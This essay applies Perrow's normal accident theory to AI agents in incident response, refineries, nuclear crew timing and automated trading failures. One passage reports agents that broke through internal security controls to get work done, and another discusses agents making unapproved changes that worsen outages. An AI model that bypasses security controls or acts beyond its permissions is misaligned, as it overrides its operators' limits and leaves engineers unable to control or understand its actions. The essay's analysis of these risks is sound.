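Noticing a problem is often the longest stage of recovery. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer at the company describes a message from a colleague at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He asked Anthropic's model, Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. He writes that he would previously have started an hour-long process of investigating and fixing. This is one case, told by the company that sells the model, so we can't tell from it how often such a diagnosis is right. But at least ten hours passed before a person noticed the missing tests, so an agent watching for them could have saved far more time than Claude saved by finding the cause.

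Agents also make some kinds of spare labor easier to get. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes how one person and an AI assistant ran a system of AI agents. In eight weeks they produced 4,286 tests, 14 scanners that look for known kinds of fault, and 22 detailed reports on past failures. One person could not have done this alone, so in Perrow's terms, the assistant supplied slack that such a small operation would not otherwise have had.

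But much of that work was a response to incidents. Each part of the system was simple and worked correctly, and every incident arose from a combination of parts, which is close to what Perrow called interactive complexity. The added tests give the operator more ways to notice a failure, but they also have to work correctly together.

Much digital work can be reversed, too. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, and a company can restore a deleted file from a backup, so the last term in the sum for time available may be days or weeks. An agent can then act in a second without tightening the coupling much. Backups and earlier versions don't help once the action has reached someone outside the company, as when an agent has emailed a customer's medical record to a stranger.

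Agents' speed may also explain fewer failures than one would expect. Among 152 incidents in which people failed to catch or repair an error, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counted 114 where the error was in a finished output that looked correct, and 38 where it carried over into an agent's later actions. The 114 outputs would have looked just as correct if the agents had worked more slowly. However, reported incidents are not a representative sample, and these proportions may change as agents take more steps on their own.

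*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a more formal objection about AI development. It compares the time between important changes in AI capability with the time needed to assess and respond to each one. Even if changes arrive faster than responses, existing safeguards may already cover the new behavior, or a developer may delay deployment until new safeguards are ready. A gap in speed is therefore a reason to check the safeguards, but it doesn't prove that they are inadequate. Similarly, an agent that sends a thousand messages a minute is harmless if they all go to a test account.

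### Should agents be the first to respond to an outage?

Software companies keep engineers "on call", meaning an alarm can wake them at night to deal with an outage. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes giving this job to agents. They would investigate every alarm, fix what they could, and wake a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected. Tane discloses that he is building a product for this, called polylane.

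His best argument is that agents would give people warnings they do not get now. Companies set their alarms to ignore small changes because waking an engineer is expensive. If an investigation costs almost nothing, a company can run thousands of checks instead of fifty, and look into a slight rise in response times before it becomes an outage. He would also have agents examine each proposed software change for possible harm before it goes live.

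Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He agrees that agents will fix many outages, but expects trouble when an agent meets a problem it cannot solve, tries anyway and makes it worse. People then arrive late and have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and perhaps an agent that is still making them. The original problem is probably hard for people too, since the agent could not solve it.

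Hochstein also doubts that better models will be easier to understand. He cites an OpenAI talk about agents that broke through internal security controls to get their work done, which no reasonable colleague would do. Engineers can usually guess what a colleague has tried, but they may find this much harder with an agent.

The two of them could be right about different outages. Suppose that every outage takes an engineer 60 minutes to fix and that the harm becomes permanent after 90. An agent now responds first. It fixes nine outages in ten within 5 minutes. On the tenth it spends 20 minutes making changes that do not work, and the engineer then needs 120 minutes. The average time falls from 60 minutes to

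0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (20 + 120) = 18.5 minutes,

yet one outage in ten now does permanent harm, and previously none did. A company that tracked only its average would think that recovery had improved greatly. If the agent had investigated the tenth outage without changing anything, the engineer would have finished after 80 minutes, within the deadline.

Much therefore depends on what the agent may do without permission. Tane suggests giving it read-only access at first, and he wants most investigations to end in a proposed change that an engineer accepts or rejects. But his design also allows automatic fixes, and his promise that engineers will sleep through the night depends on them. Hochstein's scenario can happen only if the agent can act alone, so requiring approval would reduce that danger, although people may approve proposals without checking them properly.

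The aviation cases that Woods summarizes support Hochstein's mechanism. In some, automated systems compensated for a fault in another system until the aircraft reached an unusual state from which the crew found it harder to recover. In others, the automation counteracted the crew's attempts to fix the problem, and control sometimes passed to the crew late and abruptly. These were conventional automated systems, not AI agents. The researchers also chose flights on which something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often automation prevents trouble. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a similar problem, on a smaller scale, with a current AI assistant that tended to match symptoms to a plausible fix very quickly. This once led to five successive fixes for a problem that needed one file copied. The assistant's operator now requires a full diagram of the causes before anyone makes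 a repair.

A talk published by InfoQ connects AI in incident response to the "ironies of automation", an older idea that automating routine cases leaves people with the hardest ones and takes away the practice that prepared them. An AI agent that responds first and resolves nine incidents in ten has this effect even if it never makes an incident worse.

Tane suggests a two-week test in which an agent posts its diagnosis of a company's noisiest alarm before any engineer looks at it, and the team counts how often people reach a conclusion the agent missed. This would measure diagnosis on common alarms with fairly little effort. It would reveal little about the rarer outages that Hochstein worries about, or about what happens when an agent acts on a wrong diagnosis. Woods describes a study that found AI help had both good and bad effects as the difficulty of the problem varied, and that the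 AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine.

### How much people still do

Even companies that build AI have not removed people from the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research and development, and people remained involved although AI had automated some parts. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

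That leaves roughly 12 percent with no such involvement. If a laboratory made 10,000 changes a week, that would be about 1,200 changes. The 88 percent is also weaker evidence of slack than it appears, because slack depends partly on when people are involved, and a person can steer a change at the start and never look at it again before it takes effect.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In this account, AI systems assist scientists and do not replace them. Despite the apparent conflict, this account and the October report can both be true if AI contributes a lot and people still set the pace.

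People often cite another figure, the "time horizon" of AI models, as evidence that agents are outpacing human supervision. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this is the time a human expert would typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation organization METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025 on METR's earlier tasks.

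Time horizon doesn't measure how fast a model acts or whether its actions can be undone. It would be the same whether the model finished 27 hours' worth of human work in one hour or in ten. It bears on coupling indirectly, because if people give agents longer tasks and check the work only at the end, an error in the first step can affect everything that follows before anyone sees it. A model also fails about half the time on tasks at the limit of its time horizon.

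The longer time horizons apply mostly to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In an outage, an agent can check whether the service has come back, but it is more a matter of judgment whether the agent has found the real cause or only hidden it until the next night.

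### The questions that divide the two sides

Both sides accept that agents are fast and that people can use them to find faults. They differ over facts that someone could measure.

| Question | Agents tighten coupling if | Agents loosen coupling if |
|---|---|---|
| How many actions become irreversible before a person or a monitor could stop them? | The share is large or growing | The share is small, and those actions wait for approval |
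| How well can staff take over after a year of leaving the work to agents? | They are slower or cannot do it | They are as quick as before |
| Do agents that check other agents miss the same errors? | They usually do | They miss them no more often than chance would predict |
| How long do people need after an agent's repair has failed? | Longer than if it had done nothing | No longer, because it left the system as it was |
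| What happens to the time that agents save? | Companies cut staff or take on more work | Companies keep some of it in reserve |

The last question may matter most in the long run. Under the "law of stretched systems" that Cook and Rasmussen cited, if diagnosis became faster one year, the next year's workload would require that speed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that every safety review ask whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct errors, which would at least make companies notice when they are using up the slack that faster diagnosis gave them.

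In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that the existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work organizations have automated. They propose ways to measure whether human oversight of AI research can keep pace as the research accelerates. For agents in ordinary companies, a useful start would be to record when each error occurred, when someone noticed it and when it could no longer be undone.

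## Can coupling be measured, and does it predict accidents?

Researchers have been trying to measure complexity and coupling in older technologies for about 25 years, with modest results. The main obstacle is that Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment, and people judge differently. His chart put airways and marine transport among the linear systems, but his later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists marine transport and the air transport system, including traffic control, as complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* argues that air traffic control is neither. Together, these works put air traffic control in three of the chart's four cells.

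### Could an accident record refute the theory?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, concluded that the perspective probably cannot be falsified, for two reasons. A normal accident could still happen tomorrow, however long a system has run without one. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. If the system at Three Mile Island is the reactor and its crew, the accident involved an interaction that nobody in the system had foreseen. If the system also includes the reactor's supplier, the danger had been foreseen, because one of the supplier's engineers had warned after the Davis-Besse accident against cutting the emergency injection too early.

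Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory, even if it is a truism. They argue that society does not accept it as one and so keeps setting itself up for catastrophic failures. This is a reasonable defense of the theory as a warning, but a regulator cannot use a truism to decide which of two plants to inspect first.

A safe record is evidence against a high rate of system accidents, though it cannot show that the rate is zero. Suppose a type of plant runs for 4,000 plant-years without a system accident, and the yearly chance of one is constant. If that chance were above about 1 in 1,300, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

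Several weaker claims can also be tested, and none of them requires accidents to be inevitable.

- Among plants of the same kind, the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents.
- Plants with less slack have more accidents.
- Operators fail to recover more often when the time available is short compared with the time needed.

A fair test of the first two needs accident rates for the same activity over the same period, as *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* recommends. Some researchers have instead asked how often an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not. By that standard nearly every hazardous organization looks excellent, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling were dangerous in combination, so a test of his claim must also check whether tight coupling does more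 harm in complex plants than in simple ones.

### Accidents at refineries

Refineries suit this kind of study because there are many of them and they do similar work. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf observed that very few studies had tested the theory since 1984, and he tested it statistically on these plants.

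*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes a measure of complexity that Wolf developed a year earlier in a doctoral dissertation on refineries. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where pipes meet or where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf used these to estimate the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that were highly complex and tightly coupled had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

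This is what Perrow would have expected, but there are other possible explanations. The number of states grows quickly with size. If each control point can read low, normal or high, ten points allow about 59,000 combinations and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. A refinery with more pipes also has more places to leak, so it might have more releases even if no two failures ever interacted. And a release from one corroded pipe counts as much as a release from a chain of events that nobody foresaw, although Perrow's theory is about the second kind. The index counts units and connections but has no term for delay, storage or spare capacity, so it measures only complexity.

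Wolf's next study, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), came closer to measuring slack. It examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its reliability, as indicated by accidental releases of hazardous substances. The *p*-value was .01, meaning that if there were no relationship, one at least this strong would turn up by chance in about one in a hundred such studies. The *p*-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process, which agrees with what Cook and Rasmussen saw in full hospitals.

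Money is an indirect measure of slack, though. A refinery with more money can pay for spare pumps and extra staff, but it may also have fewer accidents because its equipment is newer or its managers are better. Frequent accidents could also be the reason a refinery has less money, since it has to pay for repairs and loses production.

A companion paper on the same 70 refineries, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, somewhat eases these doubts. It controlled for complexity and coupling and still found the link between resources and releases. Resources were also related to workers' total recorded injury and illness rate. The researchers were surprised that capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with either outcome.

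This could be read as support for Perrow, because safety budgets pay for protection against foreseen failures, while uncommitted resources can be used for unforeseen ones. But refineries with poor records may have to spend the most on safety, which would hide any benefit of the spending. The injury result also counts against a special role for slack. Many workplace injuries are falls and strains, which have little to do with how quickly trouble spreads through a plant. If refineries with more uncommitted resources have fewer of these injuries too, the resources may simply be a sign of a well-run refinery. Because the paper had already held coupling constant, the remaining link must come from something its measure of coupling did not capture.

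The two papers used the same refineries and years, so they are not independent confirmations. They are reasonable evidence that resources matter to safety, and weaker evidence that resources matter because they loosen coupling.

### Complexity in a computer system

Sammarco, an engineer who worked on mine safety, wanted to measure the complexity of computer systems before anyone built them. Hopkins had complained that Perrow's theory lacked criteria for measuring complexity and coupling, and Sammarco looked for such criteria in a system's written requirements. The requirements can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. Four variables in a single chain have one path from start to finish, but adding a few cross-links and a loop gives the same four variables five independent paths. Sammarco defined 15 such measures to represent three of Perrow's attributes: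 how interconnected the parts are, how many parts depend on a shared one, and how many controls act on the same part.

Thirty-two volunteers then operated a simulated system for controlling office lights. Each used a more complex version and a simpler one in three scenarios. Half started with the complex version and half with the simpler one, so that practice would not favor either. They rated how predictable and usable the system was and how easily they could see what it was doing. Sammarco dropped four people who had given almost everything the top score, which did not match what observers had seen.

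The median rating for predictability, on a scale from 1 to 5, was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the complex version and between 4.4 and 5.0 for the simple one. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings strongly enough to pass Sammarco's threshold. A count of independent paths around the most critical parts of the system had the strongest correlation, at 0.54.

People find a system harder to predict when its graph is more tangled, and an engineer can measure the tangle in advance. That makes Perrow's idea of interactive complexity less vague. But Sammarco tested one harmless system on a fairly uniform group, mostly technical staff, and acknowledged that the measures cannot predict outcomes. Nobody had an accident, so we cannot learn from the experiment whether complex systems have more of them. The experiment also did not measure coupling. An arrow in the graph shows that the lights depend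 on a motion sensor, but not whether they respond in a tenth of a second or ten minutes.

### Measuring time directly

Engineers who assess nuclear plants measure coupling more directly, though they do not use the word. In human reliability analysis, they estimate how likely people are to fail at a particular task, such as starting a pump after an alarm, and they count a lack of time as one cause of failure. The time available is the part of coupling that matters most for recovery.

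The NRC's SPAR-H method, published in 2005, starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies these by factors for conditions such as the time available.

| Time available | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Failure is certain | Failure is certain |
| Barely adequate | 10 (about two-thirds of the nominal time) | 10 (about equal to the time required) |
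| Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Extra | 0.1 (one to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes) | 0.1 (at least 5 times the time required) |
| Expansive | 0.01 (over twice nominal, and over 30 minutes) | 0.01 (at least 50 times the time required) |

With other conditions normal, a crew with barely enough time thus has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to diagnose the problem, and a crew with expansive time has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The table is easy to use but coarse, because a few minutes either side of a boundary can change the estimated chance of failure tenfold. Most of SPAR-H's multipliers come from an older method rather than from new measurements of crew performance.

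A later method replaces the steps with a calculation. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, treats both the time needed and the time available as uncertain, and calculates the probability that the first exceeds the second:

*P*ₜ = P(time needed > time available) = ∫ [1 − *F*(*t*)] *g*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that the crew has finished by time *t*, and *g*(*t*) is the probability density of the deadline falling at *t*. The integral adds up, over every possible deadline, the chance that the deadline arrives while the crew is still working.

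Time needed includes the wait for the plant to respond. If a crew has to cool the reactor below a certain temperature, time needed runs until the reactor reaches that temperature, which may be long after someone has turned the right switch. Analysts can ask operators how long fast and slow crews take. If operators say half of crews would have a portable generator running within 30 minutes and 95 percent within 40, those two figures are enough to determine the curve.

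The NRC recommends a lognormal curve for the time needed, in which most crews finish near the median but a few take much longer. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared several curves with recorded completion times from control rooms and found that the lognormal fitted best.

### A worked example

Suppose that the time needed is lognormal with a median of 10 minutes and a log standard deviation, σ, of 0.5. About one crew in twenty then takes more than 23 minutes. If the time available is fixed, the chance of being too late is

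1 − Φ(ln(time available / median time needed) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20 minutes available, ln(20/10)/0.5 is about 1.39, and the chance is about 8 percent. The last column repeats the calculation with the smaller spread of 0.28 that the laboratory derived from control rooms.

| Time available | Too late, σ = 0.5 | Too late, σ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8% | 0.7% |
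| 10 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 99% |

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two times. Five minutes is plenty for a job that takes one minute but far too short for one that takes ten, so we cannot judge how tightly coupled a system is from its speed alone. If a company doubles the speed of a process and also halves the time its staff need to recover, the chance of being too late stays the same.

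The chance of being late depends on the spread of crew times as well as the median. With 20 minutes available, crews whose times vary more are about twelve times as likely to be late as crews with the same median and less variation. Uncertainty about the deadline also raises the chance of being late. If the 20 minutes is the median of a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.5, and the deadline and crew time are independent, that chance rises from 8 to 16 percent.

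This makes the results sensitive to rare cases, about which there is little data. In an example in the NRC report, the time needed has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24, and the time available has a median of 30 and a 95th percentile of 35. If both follow lognormal curves, the chance of being too late is 0.3 percent. If the time available follows a different standard curve with the same median and 95th percentile, the chance is 2.5 percent. If the time available is fixed at 30 minutes, it is 0.013 percent. The highest estimate is almost 200 times the lowest, and engineers can seldom check the assumptions behind them. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) develops guidance on choosing these curves from research, data analysis and expert judgment, which should make the choice less arbitrary. The method is better for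 comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for predicting how often a plant will have an accident.

### When operators misunderstand the failure

The calculation of *P*ₜ assumes that the crew works at a normal pace without complications. Misunderstandings, and errors that people make because they feel rushed, go into a separate probability, *P*_c, which in turn assumes that there is enough time. The NRC then combines the two:

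total chance of failure = 1 − (1 − *P*_c)(1 − *P*ₜ).

If *P*ₜ is 8 percent and *P*_c is 10 percent, the total is about 17 percent. Separating the two is convenient, but in many accidents, such as Three Mile Island, the crew runs out of time because it has misunderstood the failure.

Another calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose nine crews in ten understand the failure and need a median of 10 minutes, as before. The tenth misdiagnoses it at first and needs a median of 120 minutes, with the same σ of 0.5.

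| Time available | Too late if every crew understands the failure | Too late if one crew in ten misunderstands it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8% | 17% |
| 60 minutes | 0.02% | 9% |

If every crew understands the failure, an extra 40 minutes almost eliminates the danger. If crews occasionally misdiagnose it at first, the same 40 minutes only halves the danger, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from those crews. This makes tight coupling and interactive complexity hard to assess separately, since a margin that is generous for crews who understand the failure may leave no spare time for crews who misdiagnose it.

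The NRC method partly addresses this problem by letting analysts reduce *P*_c if the crew could discover and correct its mistake, but only if four conditions hold: the failed step can still be done correctly, there are signs that something is wrong, someone is responsible for watching for them, and they appear early enough. At Three Mile Island, all four arguably held for the first hour or so. The crew could still close a block valve, the pipe below the relief valve was hot, the crew was watching the panel, and there was time to act. The NRC also warns that recovery is less likely when it depends on the same circumstances as the original error. The method gives no standard figure for recovery, so analysts have to judge how likely a confused crew is to reconsider.

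### Known faults that nobody fixed

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of US military software, argues that many accidents blamed on complexity and tight coupling originate earlier, in how the armed forces buy software. Officials usually write the requirements first, a contractor then builds to them, and the people who will use the system test it near the end. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive, so known faults stay in.

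In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defense battery had failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The system was complex and fast, but some people had foreseen this interaction.

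In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, and a third battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. The crew that shot down the British aircraft had about one minute to decide. That is very tight coupling, but the system had already had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemies in training exercises. One of the three incidents fits Perrow's theory better, because when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their signals could combine to show a missile that did not exist, which would have been hard to discover during development.

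The evidence on the Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is also mixed. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, argued that the display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different moments, and they reported that the climbing airliner was descending. But the computer may also have given the airliner's tracking number to a Navy aircraft that was landing elsewhere, which looks much more like a system accident. Sources even disagree about the time available. *Machine Failing* counts four minutes from the airliner's appearance on the radar screen to the decision to fire, whereas Rudolph and Repenning say the crew had seven minutes to identify it.

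The choice of cases strengthens the argument because other writers had used the same accidents to illustrate normal accidents or poor organization. The main weakness is hindsight. Anyone who works backward from an accident will probably find that somebody had complained, and the study does not count the known faults that never hurt anyone. Perrow made much the same point about the memo that circulated before Three Mile Island. The Vincennes case partly addresses this objection, because government auditors finished their interviews about weak testing of the ship's combat system in March 1988, four months before the ship shot down the airliner.

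This explanation accounts for the fault, and tight coupling, in the form of the one-minute deadline, accounts for the Patriot crew's failure to correct it. But the explanation makes it harder to show that coupling predicts accidents, because the armed forces often buy fast, complex weapons through a rigid process. Researchers who found more accidents among these weapons could blame coupling for harm that comes partly from how the software was bought. To separate the two causes, they would need to record whether anyone knew about each fault beforehand, and for how long.

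## What automated trading shows about failures faster than people

The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had about a minute to decide. Staff at a trading firm may have far less time. Financial markets are probably the longest-running case of connected machines that act faster than their supervisors. *Moore’s Law vs. Murphy’s Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) dates the first electronic exchange, NASDAQ, to 1971, though people still made most trades by telephone and on trading floors well into the 1980s. In October 1987 an automated selling program helped start a crash that took a whole day. In 2010 a similar chain of events took about half an hour. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) reports that the fastest algorithms now react in millionths or even billionths of a second.

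Most trading algorithms still follow rules that people wrote, such as selling when a price falls by a certain amount. Current AI agents built on language models can read the news, assess a company and choose a trade that nobody specified. They are also much slower, because they must wait for the model's output. Automated trading is therefore good evidence of how extreme speed affects recovery, but weaker evidence of how AI agents will behave.

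### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account of the crash in September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary, with times in US Eastern time.

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. These orders act as a buffer because a large sale moves the price little when many buyers are waiting.

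At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Its target would be 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 were traded, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 were. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account.

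High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price fell about 3 percent. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, and the fund's algorithm sold faster in response to the higher volume, although few of the new trades came from buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

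The programs then began to pass the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to rise.

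Individual stocks had a second crisis. Many firms' systems had automatically paused trading because prices had moved too far, and staff had to check whether the data were wrong before restarting the systems. Some firms withdrew completely. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny each, a placeholder price that nobody had expected to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges canceled the extreme trades after the market closed.

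The importance of the fund's order is disputed. It made up only about 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day. That percentage understates its effect, because the algorithm was selling into a market that had already lost more than half its waiting buyers. But the fund sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterward, while prices were rising, so its selling alone cannot explain the fall. Lo adds that in 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. They alleged that his orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders in the E-Mini until 2:40 p.m., a minute before the steep fall began.

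### What the five-second pause did

The exchange's software stopped trading automatically, under a rule that Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, explained to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. The software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds if stop orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points. During a pause, no trades happen, but traders and their programs can cancel or change orders and enter most kinds of new ones.

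The E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. It reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes. CME Group (2010) said that the pause gave traders time to supply buy orders and that this ultimately led to the rally.

The timing supports this, and so does the continued fall, for minutes, of many individual stocks that had no such pause. But Duffy also told Congress that several firms had started buying again just before the pause, so the recovery may already have begun. The stocks had another problem, because many of their usual buyers had withdrawn. The exchange also had an interest in showing that its own safeguard worked. We can't tell from one crash what would have happened without the pause.

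Five seconds is also too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing, so most of the new orders probably came from programs, or from people who had already decided what to do. The pause gave the market more time to recover, and five seconds was enough mainly because software needs so little time. A separate rule would have halted the whole stock market, but at that time of day it applied only if the Dow Jones index fell 20 percent, and the index fell just under 10 percent.

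### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its systems bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

The system, called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once a parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

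In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. Engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received orders with the reused setting and started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders.

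Senior staff saw a large position building up at the market's opening. But it appeared in an account that combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and lagged when volume was high. The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

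By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, and a competitor soon acquired it.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so they would have passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading before anyone noticed it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some other strategies.

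Knight's failure has some features of a normal accident. An old function, a moved counter, a reused setting and a missed server combined in a way nobody at the firm had foreseen. But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented it, and Perrow did not count accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes as normal accidents. The case is better evidence that tight coupling can make an ordinary mistake worse than that some accidents can't be prevented.

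### How much time people had

| | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Early sign of trouble | Fewer waiting buy orders, by 2:30 p.m. | Error e-mails from 8:01 a.m. |
| Start of rapid harm | 2:41 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. |
| End of rapid harm | 2:45:28 p.m. for futures, about 3:00 p.m. for most stocks | After about 45 minutes |
| What ended it | A preset pause and returning buyers | Knight stopped sending orders |
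| Harm undone later | Exchanges canceled the most extreme trades | Knight still lost over $460 million |

In both cases the harm grew with every trade, so there was no single deadline like the melting of a reactor core. Knight took 45 minutes to stop its faulty trading and lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, a firm that could survive losing $100 million would have had about 10 minutes to stop.

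Knight also had time to act before those 45 minutes began. The first e-mail arrived at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, and the server had been missed even earlier. The failure moved faster than people only after trading began, so someone who read the first e-mail when it arrived could have worked on the problem at a normal pace.

Knight's staff noticed the trouble soon after trading began and spent most of the time trying to understand it, though they could have stopped it without understanding it. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, a broker can disconnect a faulty system and investigate afterward. The broker would still own the shares it had bought, but it would stop buying more. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

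### Why one careful firm cannot protect the market

Min and Borch studied how trading firms handle these risks. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions. They also visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies.

They describe automated markets as complex because thousands of traders with different strategies interact across 13 national stock exchanges and more than 40 other trading venues in the United States. The algorithms' combined behavior is often unpredictable, even though each may be predictable on its own. They call the markets tightly coupled because algorithms monitor and react to each other's orders almost instantly. A price change in Chicago can move prices on the New York exchanges' computers in New Jersey within milliseconds.

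Tyler Capital had adopted many habits of high-reliability organizations. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables that the firm used to monitor its trading, which lay far apart so that one accident would not break both. The trading system was in Chicago's exchange data center and kept working, and the firm had a slower way to monitor it. The head of trading decided that the slower monitoring was not good enough and used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. In 2018 the firm hired lawyers to simulate a disastrous failure and question the staff about it as a regulator would.

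This was a cautious response, but it took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster if their trading had actually failed. They still conclude that such habits need automatic safeguards as a backup, since Knight lost its independence because of 45 minutes of trading.

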